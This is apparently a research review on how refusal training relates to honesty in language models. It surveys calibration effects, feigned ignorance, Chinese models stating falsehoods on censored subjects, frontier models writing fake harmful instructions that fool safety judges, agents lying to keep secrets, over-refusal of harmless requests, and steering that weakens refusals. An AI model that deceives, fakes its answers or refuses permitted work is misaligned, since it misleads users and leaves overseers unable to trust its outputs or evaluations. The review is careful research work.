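Suppose a model answers 100 questions, claims 80% confidence each time and gets 80 right. Its calibration error is zero. Refusal training then makes it decline 20 of the questions, all of which it would have answered correctly. It gets 60 of the other 80 right, so its accuracy falls to 75% and its calibration error rises to 0.05. Nothing about its beliefs has changed. The result depends entirely on which questions it declines:

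| Questions refused | Right answers among the rest | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 100 | 80% | 0 |
| 20 it would have got right | 60 of 80 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 16 it would have got right and 4 wrong | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0 |
| 20 it would have got wrong | 80 of 80 | 100% | 0.20 |

The model in the last row declines exactly when it would be wrong, which is what a user would want, but it has the worst calibration error in the table. The earlier prediction that refusal training leaves the remaining answers as accurate as before was about repeated answers to one question. Across many questions, it holds only if the model is equally likely to refuse questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong. A model trained to refuse in response to sensitive words may not meet this condition, because it could easily refuse questions about well-known facts in religion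 or crime and still answer questions about obscure facts in chemistry.

Researchers can correct for this by comparing both versions of a model on the same questions. In the second row, the original model was also right on 60 of the 80 questions that the new one still answers, and it was equally confident, so the comparison correctly shows no change.

A refusal can also misdescribe the request. In an example from *Refuse without Refusal*, a model asked how to blow up a balloon replied that it could not provide information on anything that might cause harm. This is an honest mistake if the model represents the question as dangerous, which the similarity scores from Lu and colleagues make plausible. It is closer to dishonesty if the model represents the question as harmless but repeats a phrase from its training anyway. Asking the same model in a separate conversation whether inflating a balloon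 is dangerous, or examining its internal activity, would help distinguish the two cases.

### "I can't" and "I won't"

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified the wording of refusals in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and had GPT-5.5 label the replies using a codebook they had tested on human annotators. The models did not comply in 77% of cases. Of those replies, 90% were explicit, directly rejecting the request, and the other 10% left the user to infer the refusal. No model hedged its refusals with phrases like "I may not be able to".

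| Reason given for refusing | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Ethics: the request is harmful, illegal or improper | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| Policy: the model's rules forbid it | 6% |
| Incapacity: the model lacks the ability, access or knowledge | 1% |

Models differed greatly in the reasons they gave for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, compared with 0–4% for those from early 2026.

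The codebook counts "I cannot do this" and "I will not comply" as the same kind of refusal, so the study does not show how often models used one in place of the other. There is some justification for grouping them, because people often say "I can't" about things they are able but not permitted to do. When a lawyer says she can't discuss a client's case, listeners understand that she still knows about it. Similarly, a user who asks for a bomb recipe and reads "I can't help with that" is unlikely to be misled.

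"I can't" is more likely to mislead when it comes from a language model, because there are many things a model really cannot do. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into two kinds. "Cannot" refusals arise because the model lacks a skill, a type of output such as images, or the necessary information. "Should not" refusals arise from law, privacy, dangerous information, explicit content or a developer's instructions. A request can fall under both headings, as when a user asks a text-only model for an explicit image. The paper also describes one kind of "should not" refusal in terms of ability, defining a legal refusal as one where the model is not "able" to carry out an instruction because it would be illegal.

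One refusal in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit shows how this can confuse a user. Someone asked for guidance on creating a site for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech, and Llama-3-8B replied, "I cannot create a website that features debatable content." This could mean that the model is unable to build websites or that it objects to the content. A user who believes the model is unable to help may give up or try a more capable one, while a user who knows it is unwilling can ask why, rephrase the request or look elsewhere.

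"I can't" is therefore misleading when a user could reasonably take it to mean that the model lacks the ability and nothing else in the reply corrects that impression. An ethical or policy reason usually corrects it. The 23% of refusals that gave no reason may have misled some users, but all the prompts in that study were harmful, so most users could probably have guessed that the model was unwilling rather than unable. "I can't" with no reason would be much harder to interpret in reply to a question about the poverty rate.

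### How often refusals plead ignorance

Feigned ignorance is worse than an ambiguous "I can't", because it gives the user no sign that the model is withholding anything. *Refusal Steering* lists it among 12 kinds of refusal in its instructions for the judge model. In one example, a model asked to explain evolution replies that it is "drawing a blank" and suggests a biology textbook. The instructions also tell the judge not to confuse feigned ignorance with real uncertainty about specialised or recent matters.

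The category shows that researchers consider the behaviour worth looking for, but not how often it occurs, because the judge returns only "refusal" or "not refusal" and doesn't report which of the 12 kinds it recognised. The category's boundaries are also loose. Another example in it is a long, confident account of Tiananmen Square in 1989 that describes New Year lanterns and leaves out the protests, which is closer to the false answers some deployed models give on censored subjects than to a claim not to know.

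The closest figure for how often models refuse by claiming ignorance comes from Li, Wang and colleagues, who attribute 1% of refusals to incapacity. That is roughly 25 of the 2,460 or so refusals among the 3,200 replies they collected. Only some of these can have been claims of ignorance, since the category also includes missing tools and statements such as "I don't have emotions". Current models therefore very rarely refuse plainly harmful requests by claiming not to know.

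That figure could still miss some cases. Li, Wang and colleagues recorded one reason per reply, normally the one nearest to the words of refusal, so a claim of ignorance next to an ethical objection might not be counted. When they checked the judge model against human labels, it chose a different reason for 5 of 77 refusals, an error rate well above 1%. More importantly, models may be more likely to say "I don't know" to a harmless but sensitive factual question, because it doesn't give them the obvious and acceptable reason to refuse that a harmful request does. Measuring this directly would mean counting claims of ignorance on sensitive questions that the model can be shown to answer correctly elsewhere.

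### What developers tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company also uses it in training. According to the passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself but should be open that it is not helping, which the constitution calls being a "transparent conscientious objector". If Claude helps only in part, it should make that clear, and it should not give a deliberately worse answer while implying that this is its best.

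Under this rule, Claude could still over-refuse, for example by answering the poverty question with "I would rather not discuss that" and no explanation. But it could not claim ignorance of a figure it knew, or give a vague answer as if it had nothing better.

*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow developers' written rules, quotes guidance that appears to be OpenAI's, since it tells the assistant not to mention that OpenAI trained it. The guidance recommends a short apology and a "brief statement of inability to comply with the request", such as "I can't help with that", without preachiness. When a user asked for a phishing message, GPT-4.1's one-line "I can't" satisfied the guidance. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2 explained why they were refusing, but failed for being judgmental. A rule against lecturing users can therefore favour less informative refusals.

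By contrast, the helpfulness score in safe-completion training rewards a model for refusing openly and giving a reason. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour, describes itself as the main source of transparency about how the models behave. It also promises further disclosure when OpenAI changes that behaviour significantly, for example to comply with local law. These published rules help people who read them interpret a refusal, but a user who sees only "I can't" still has to guess whether the model lacks the answer or is withholding it.

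## Deployed models that say false things about matters they know

Even an unexplained refusal shows the user that an answer is missing, but a false answer does not. Researchers have reported false answers in place of refusals from Chinese models asked about censored political subjects and from frontier models asked for harmful instructions. The evidence for the Chinese models is much stronger.

### Testing models on censored subjects

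*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Earlier research on lying mostly used models that researchers had trained to lie or hide something. Such models may behave differently from a released product that says false things because of how its company trained it.

GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, Taiwan, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for accuracy, from 0 for a false answer to 100 for a correct one, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, limiting how many came from any one subject. They used ten to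 tune their methods and the other 90 for the tests.

They also needed a list of true facts for each question. To build it, they had GPT-4.1-mini, which answers such questions accurately, reply to each one 20 times. They split the replies into single facts and kept those that appeared at least three times and that another model confirmed, which left more than 1,500. For a question about the symbols people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests, the list includes candles and the image of "Tank Man".

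Each model then answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash marked the refusals and checked whether each remaining answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact on the list.

| Model | Answers that refused | Answers that contradicted a fact | Share of facts mentioned per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (for comparison) | 0.0% | 3.9% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.4% | 36.6% | 44.9% |
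| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.6% | 45.4% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16.1% | 37.6% | 14.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6% | 43.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.0% | 43.8% | 25.4% |

All five Chinese models contradicted the facts at least twice as often as they refused. For example, when asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B replied that the government had always been committed to protecting them. The models also often omitted facts. About half of DeepSeek-R1's answers neither refused nor contradicted any of the listed facts, but its answers mentioned only 15% of the facts on average.

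The balance between falsehoods and refusals depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. A refusal scored 50 and a falsehood close to 0, so a question that Qwen3-32B always refused was unlikely to be chosen. Casademunt and colleagues say they could easily have chosen questions that the model always refuses. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's models played no part in the selection, so their results show that the falsehoods are not unique to Qwen. None of these percentages is an estimate of how often a model misleads people in ordinary use.

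The list of facts has its own weakness, because one American model supplied it and another checked it. This matters little for the events of a particular day in 1989, but more for disputed descriptions of government policy, where a "contradiction" may reflect a disagreement between sources.

### Do the models know the truth?

Casademunt and colleagues have several kinds of evidence that the models know more than they say. This evidence matters because a model that has learned only the official account can also give a false answer, which would be untruthful but not dishonest by the definitions used here.

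The simplest evidence that the models know these facts is that they sometimes give the true answer. The researchers pooled all ten answers to each question and counted a fact as mentioned if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. By this measure, Qwen3-32B mentioned 69% of the facts, although a single answer contained only 45% on average. It contradicted 22% of the facts more often than it stated them, and never mentioned the remaining 9%.

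DeepSeek-R1 looked much less knowledgeable, since 49% of the facts appeared in none of its ten answers. The researchers then added material unrelated to China to the model's context, and one method of doing this reduced that share to 4%. The added material contained none of these facts, so the model must already have known them.

Further training on unrelated examples of honest behaviour had a similar effect on the two smaller models:

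| Measure | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of facts mentioned per answer | 44.9% → 55.4% | 14.1% → 52.3% |
| Answers that contradicted a fact | 36.6% → 32.9% | 45.4% → 37.0% |

The training got the models to state many facts they had omitted, but it removed fewer of their falsehoods. For Qwen3-32B, the drop in falsehoods is small enough to be noise. Training on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset from Zhu and colleagues' calibration tests, also made the models more truthful, though by less, so the improvement does not come only from the honesty of the examples. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that any further training may partly undo the censorship.

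None of the methods removed every false answer. The best result came from changing DeepSeek-R1's context, which reduced the share of answers with a contradicted fact from 37.6% to 5.6%. GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 3.9%, so some of the remaining 5.6% may be ordinary error.

The models could also recognise their false answers. The researchers showed each of the two smaller models its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of the untruthful answers and 8% of the truthful ones as inaccurate. GPT-4.1-mini, judging the same answers, flagged 90% and 6%. These tests left out answers that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful.

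Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking flagged 95% of its untruthful answers when they appeared to come from another model. When asked in a follow-up whether its own last response had been inaccurate or biased, it reported a problem with only 21% of the untruthful answers and 52% of the truthful ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a milder effect of apparent authorship on exam questions, where models were more confident in an answer that appeared to be their own.

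Recognising a false answer is weaker evidence of knowledge than supplying the true one, because a model could learn to reject false answers by distrusting anything that sounds like a government statement. Knowing what critics of the Chinese government say is also different from representing it as true. A model trained on both the critics' and the government's accounts might repeat either one, depending on the context, without representing either as true.

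The probes bear on this second doubt because the researchers trained them on general facts, such as the blue whale being the largest mammal. Each training pair used the same true sentence, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. On the censored subjects, the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking flagged 69% of untruthful answers and only 3% of truthful ones. The probe for Qwen3-32B flagged 86% of untruthful answers but also 43% of truthful ones, so it is a poor guide. The case for dishonesty is therefore strongest for plain facts that a model states correctly in some answers and denies in others.

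### What other researchers have measured

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found a similar pattern with questions chosen in a different way. They put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, gave shorter answers and were more often inaccurate. These differences shrank on less sensitive questions, which would not happen if the Chinese models were simply worse. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language of the question mattered less than the model's country of origin.

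General caution does not explain the pattern either. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed only where the political activity in each request took place: in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. They were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors there target collective action more than criticism. In Chinese, the models more often changed the subject instead of refusing, so counting refusals in one language can miss much of the censorship.

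*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals. It also compared the model's visible reasoning with its final answers, which differed most on politically sensitive prompts. Critical or factual material appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and was sometimes replaced with language in line with the Chinese government's position. This is close to direct evidence of withholding, since the model had just written the missing content.

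Part of this behaviour must lie in the models themselves, not in filters on a company's website, because Casademunt and colleagues found it in Qwen models that they could run and retrain themselves. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, cites similar evidence that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained to imitate it. The censorship may not pass on completely, since Casademunt and colleagues tried a version of Meta's Llama trained this way and dropped it from their study because it produced falsehoods much less often than R1 did.

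Models from other countries also withhold political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They looked for "hard" censorship, meaning refusals and stock denials, and "soft" censorship, meaning answers that leave out or play down important facts. They found both kinds across the models, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience, though a single model seldom showed both. These categories cover refusal and omission, so the results do not show that Western models also make false statements about these people.

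### The Chinese rules

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Providers must also pass a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, a technical document supplies the criteria. TC260, a national standards committee, published the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February of that year. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) made it a national standard, in force since November 1, 2025. Qwen3-32B came out before that date, while the 2024 document was still in place.

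The standard sets a minimum refusal rate for questions a model should refuse and a maximum for legitimate questions it should answer. According to an explainer by Tech Jacks Solutions, a provider keeps a bank of at least 500 questions of each kind. The model is tested on 300 questions from each bank and must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second.

Together, the two targets may encourage false answers, though neither requires them. A provider would risk failing the second test if its model declined every question about Chinese history or ethnic minorities. But an answer that follows the official account is not a refusal and contains nothing forbidden. This is an inference from the targets that no developer has confirmed.

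It is also unclear how closely developers follow the standards. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, says the standards reflect Chinese leaders' concern that AI tools could produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable, but that companies racing to release new models may or may not heed them. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation causes the censorship. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons between countries can't settle whether it does, because Chinese and American models differ in training data, design and alignment methods as well as in the laws that apply to them.

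### What the case says about harmlessness training

The Chinese models show that a released model can give false answers on subjects its developer wants it to avoid, even when it can supply the facts. They do not show which kind of training produced those answers, because the developers have not published the data responsible. There are at least three possibilities:

| What the model learned from | How the falsehoods would arise |
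|---|---|
| Refusals of sensitive questions | As a side effect, when the model avoids the truth without openly refusing |
| Model answers that give the official account | By imitation, because the developer wanted those answers |
| State media in the pretraining text | Before any post-training took place |

Only the first possibility would be evidence that refusal training makes models dishonest. Under the second, the developer would have taught the falsehood directly. The third is at least part of the explanation, because research cited by Liu and colleagues found state-controlled media in training data and showed that exposure to it shifts a model's answers. Testing a Qwen base model on the same 90 questions would help separate the third possibility from the other two, but Casademunt and colleagues compared only post-trained models.

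Political censorship also has a different aim from most harmlessness training. Developers train models to refuse requests for weapon-making instructions because accurate instructions could help someone build a weapon, not because they care what users believe about chemistry. Censors do care what people believe, so a false account of a protest can serve their purpose better than silence.

The closest counterpart in ordinary harmlessness training would be data that penalise accurate but unflattering statements about a group of people, as in the poverty rate example. The Chinese case makes it more plausible that such data could produce falsehoods. But the political claim that safety training makes AI lie would require American or European developers to have trained models this way, and the Chinese case is not evidence that they have.

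Models can also say false things when they are instructed, rather than trained, to withhold something. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents had to keep a fact confidential while carrying out a task that led others to ask about it. They could complete the whole task only by misleading someone, revealing the secret or declining to explain. In the main experiment, 20 agents recognised in their private reasoning that a claim was false and then made it anyway. Of these, 18 first argued themselves out of the doubt, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. The instruction to keep a secret did not force any agent to lie, because an agent could always have declined to give a reason. The result also makes dishonesty harder to define, because some agents no longer treated the claim as false in their reasoning when they made it.

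### Fake answers to harmful requests

A model asked for dangerous instructions can refuse, comply, or write something that looks like the instructions but would not work. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some frontier models prefer the third option even when they are free to refuse.

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, researchers told each model that it could not be helpful, honest and harmless all at once, and had it choose which to give up. It could refuse (giving up helpfulness), comply (giving up harmlessness) or write a convincing but fake answer (giving up honesty). The model saw an example of each, reasoned about the choice and then wrote its reply. The researchers tested more than 80 models this way, according to a summary by Paper Notes.

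Gemini 2.5 Pro chose dishonesty 59% of the time, according to the September 2025 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research newsletter. Models from the same developer could differ sharply, as Paper Notes lists Grok 3 as rarely choosing the fake answer and Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 as often choosing it. More capable models were not clearly more willing to deceive (the correlation across 41 models was 0.21, which could be due to chance), but their fake answers were more convincing.

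According to the newsletter, this experiment measures what models say they prefer when given a set of options, not whether they send fake answers to real users without prompting, and the evidence on that is inconclusive. The set-up may have suggested the idea, since it presented a fake answer as one of three acceptable replies and showed the model how to write one. The 59% is therefore not the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro deceives people who ask for something harmful.

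Panfilov and colleagues found no apparent cause for why some models chose deception and others did not. According to Paper Notes, they considered the type of post-training, the ability to reason at length, and a general tendency to lie, but none explained the difference. The theory of reward training suggests another possible cause, which is a grader that cannot tell whether instructions work. Testing this would require the graders that developers used, or a new training run that compares graders that can tell with graders that cannot.

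Deliberately wrong chemistry answers are hard to study, because a model may give a wrong answer simply because it doesn't know the right one. The researchers therefore used math problems whose answers they could check, and set each problem in either a harmful or a harmless story. The calculation was the same in both, so a model that got it wrong only when the story was harmful probably knew how to solve it.

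Probes could detect the deception. Paper Notes reports that in three models with about 32 billion parameters, probes flagged at least 99.6% of the fake answers to harmful requests and at most 4.8% of replies to ordinary ones. Those two groups are easier to separate because they differ in subject as well as honesty. The mathematics problems were a fairer test, because the probe had to tell correct answers from newly wrong ones. Probes on small models failed this test, but those on larger models achieved an F1 score above 0.75. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of deceptive answers that the probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

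### Is it wrong to deceive a malicious user?

A fake answer is dishonest under the definition used here, whoever receives it. People disagree about whether it is also a fault.

The case for deception is that it protects people better than a refusal. An attacker who is refused knows the attempt failed and can reword the request and try again. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposes sending suspected attackers a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak, so that they stop trying. A second model checks that the fake is convincing enough. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) applies a similar idea to longer conversations. One component rewrites the assistant's reply so that it seems to answer part of the question but contains nothing usable, and another asks follow-up questions to reveal the user's intent.

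Panfilov and colleagues also found that fake answers can mislead automated attacks. Paper Notes describes an experiment in which an attack program searched for text that would make a model produce harmful instructions. An automated judge scored the text it found as successful, but a probe classified 96% of the resulting answers as fakes. One view is that someone who asks for help with a serious crime has no claim to an honest answer, and that the false instructions harm nobody.

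The opposing view is that an assistant should refuse openly. An open refusal keeps dangerous information from the user just as well as a fake answer does, and the model doesn't have to say anything false. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark of ethical dilemmas in which Anthropic's recent Claude models differed from other models most on honesty. They also preferred refusing a task to breaking a norm. The article quotes Claude's constitution, under which Claude's standards of honesty should be "substantially higher" than those in ordinary human ethics.

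A practical objection to giving malicious users fake answers is that a model cannot reliably tell who they are. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The model would give fake answers to 95 malicious requests and 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its fake answers would go to people who had done nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, but many models refuse far more than 2% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Wrongly refusing a technician's question about wiring wastes some of the technician's time, but a subtly wrong answer could cause an accident.

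Fake answers also make models harder to test. Developers measure safety partly by attacking their own models and having automated judges count how many attacks succeed. Panfilov and colleagues had models produce deliberate fakes, which fooled every judge they tried that read only the output. A developer could believe a model is dangerous when its harmful answers do not work. The reverse error is worse, because someone who assumes the harmful answers are fake may overlook a real one.

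The remaining worry is that a model trained to deceive attackers might also deceive other people. An earlier issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) covers an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of incorrect advice about subjects such as health and law. The models trained on incorrect data then misbehaved in response to 60–70% of unrelated prompts. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a much weaker effect in mid-sized models. Researchers trained these models on false but plausible reasoning that the models had written, and the results were usually similar to those from training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew led to little dishonesty elsewhere.

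Neither experiment trained a model to deceive only users who seem malicious. Deception trained this way might be easier to contain, or it might spread to sensitive but harmless requests, as refusals do. The two honeypot proposals reduce this risk by using separate components for the deception, so the assistant itself does not have to learn it. But the technician would still receive the fake answer if the detector made a mistake.

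## Evidence from inside the models on refusal and truthfulness

Refusal training could affect honesty if a model used some of the same internal components to refuse requests and to report facts. Changing one behaviour might then change the other, even on questions unrelated to harm. Researchers have looked for these components by altering a model's internal activity and recording how its answers change.

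### Directions and attention heads

While a model reads a prompt, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations (4,096 in Llama 3 8B). Researchers can average the activations separately for two groups of prompts, such as French and English ones, and subtract the English average from the French one. The difference is a "direction" associated with French. Researchers can then steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations, which may make it switch to French. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

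An attention head is a small component that moves information from one token's position to another's. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 of them. Researchers can switch off one head at a time and record which answers become less likely.

Such interventions give stronger evidence than a probe does, because if steering along a direction changes a behaviour, the direction can influence that behaviour. The change does not show which training created the direction, or that the direction affects nothing else. A large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so careful experiments also test pushes of the same size in random directions for comparison.

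### Steering a model toward truthfulness

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested whether making a model more truthful weakens its refusals. They applied two existing methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One strengthens attention heads associated with true answers, and the other steers the model's activations along a learned "truthful" direction. Both methods raised the model's score on *TruthfulQA* but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

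They then made their own direction by training a small add-on to the model on *TruthfulQA* questions paired with wrong answers. This direction pointed toward hallucination, so steering the opposite way should make the model more truthful. They tested this steering on held-out *TruthfulQA* questions and on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject, using a safety classifier to identify unsafe replies.

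| Steering strength | *TruthfulQA* accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 toward hallucination | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 toward truthfulness | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Mild steering changed little. At strength 3, accuracy was 5.8 percentage points above the starting level, but the model gave unsafe replies to more than a quarter of the AdvBench requests. At the strongest setting, it answered about three-quarters.

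The accuracy figures depend heavily on the scoring method. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model without steering scores 34.8% on a standard multiple-choice form of *TruthfulQA*, which is higher than the best steered score here.

Strong steering may also have disrupted the model more generally. Two of the sample replies open with the garbled words "I'm't" and "I'm'd", and Mahmoud and colleagues report no comparison with steering along random directions. Accuracy rose, so the model had not broken down completely, but the loss of refusals could still be a side effect that has little to do with truth. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that steering toward unrelated traits can also strengthen or weaken refusals, depending on how the trait's direction lines up with the refusal direction.

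That side effect is at least partly avoidable. Li and Kasneci's *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026) steered models toward traits such as self-awareness, then corrected the steering to protect refusals. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering raised the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 35.0%. The corrected steering lowered it to 15.7% and largely kept the intended effect. The study did not test truthfulness, but its result makes it less likely that such a trade-off is built into the model.

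### The overlap between attention heads

To explain their result, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for attention heads that contribute to both hallucination and refusal. They gave the model 800 *TruthfulQA* questions, each with a right and a wrong option, and scored each head by switching it off:

C = (fall in log-probability of the wrong answer) − (fall in log-probability of the right answer)

If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, C is 0.4, and the head supports the wrong answer. A second search paired refusals with harmful replies. The two searches found many of the same heads, and interfering with 20 of them weakened the model's refusals.

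The overlap could have other causes. Both searches asked the model to reply with only "A" or "B", so a head that helps the model choose a letter could appear in both. The second search also used only the 157 requests on which steering had already overcome the model's refusal, which favours heads that the steering affects. Chance would also produce some overlap, about 10 heads if each search picked 100 of the 1,024 at random. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how interfering with the shared heads affected refusals, but not truthfulness.

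### Does refusal training lower truthfulness?

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that overly aggressive alignment can suppress a model's knowledge. A trade publication went further, claiming in a headline that censored models hallucinate more. The steering experiment supports neither claim, because researchers pushed a model toward truthfulness and measured the effect on refusal. To test the headline's claim, they would have to strengthen refusal and measure whether the answers the model still gave became less true.

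The paper's other results also count against a fixed trade-off. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct further on harmless common-sense questions using several methods, including their own, which protects the features associated with refusal during training.

| Version | *TruthfulQA*, multiple choice | Unsafe replies, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 34.8% | 0.77% |
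| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 9.23% |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on (LoRA) | 33.2% | 2.88% |
| Fine-tuning with refusal features protected | 36.5% | 0.58% |

Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals without making the model more truthful, while the version with protected refusals had the highest truthfulness score. The gain of 1.7 percentage points is small, but it indicates that the model did not have to give up refusals to become more truthful.

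An earlier study, *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite relationship in two models that process both images and text. Defences against jailbreaks reduced hallucination, and methods for reducing hallucination helped the models resist jailbreaks. In one example, a prompt meant to prevent jailbreaks also corrected the models' answers about an optical illusion. Mahmoud and colleagues used different models and methods, so the two studies do not contradict each other, but together they show that the relationship can go in either direction.

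Mahmoud and colleagues also illustrate their argument with a politically sensitive question, whether Black people commit more crimes than white people. The ordinary model refuses to discuss it, while the "truthful" reply lists crime rates for six racial and ethnic groups and attributes them to the FBI. All six rates end in either 44.6 or 44.9, which would be very unlikely in real statistics. The paper presents the list as factual without comparing it with FBI data. The example shows that the model became more willing to answer, but it doesn't show that the model became more truthful. If the model invented the rates, the ordinary model's open refusal was more honest than the "truthful" reply.

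### Known names and the default "can't answer" response

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer when it lacks an answer. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that they can match to a concept, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model activates features for known names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate the known-name and known-answer features strongly enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model apologises and says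 it cannot find a record of him.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport at random, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied as if it were unsure.

The same mechanism can cause a false answer when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known name" features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

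Post-training appears to have made this model more honest about its ignorance. According to the full paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, when Claude received the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". The Jordan experiment also suggests that a model could feign ignorance of a fact it knows if some other influence suppressed its "known answer" features for that fact. The researchers did not find that safety training does this.

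Harmful requests activated a different set of features. When a user asked for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, features for specific dangers activated more general "harmful request" features, which led the model to refuse. The researchers suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to refusal.

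These case studies cover only part of what the model does. Some changes worked only when the researchers made them much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* cites earlier work that found similar features in another model, a small one from Google.

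### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A model can also refuse a request that it does not represent as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction, they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

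The researchers then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

The harmfulness half of this test is more convincing than the refusal half. The refusal direction makes refusal words such as "No" more likely, so the answer might have stayed the same whatever the model's judgment was. When a reader raised a related point, the researchers replied that steering along this direction may produce words of refusal more than a true decision to decline. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also supports a separation between harm and refusal, reporting a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS.

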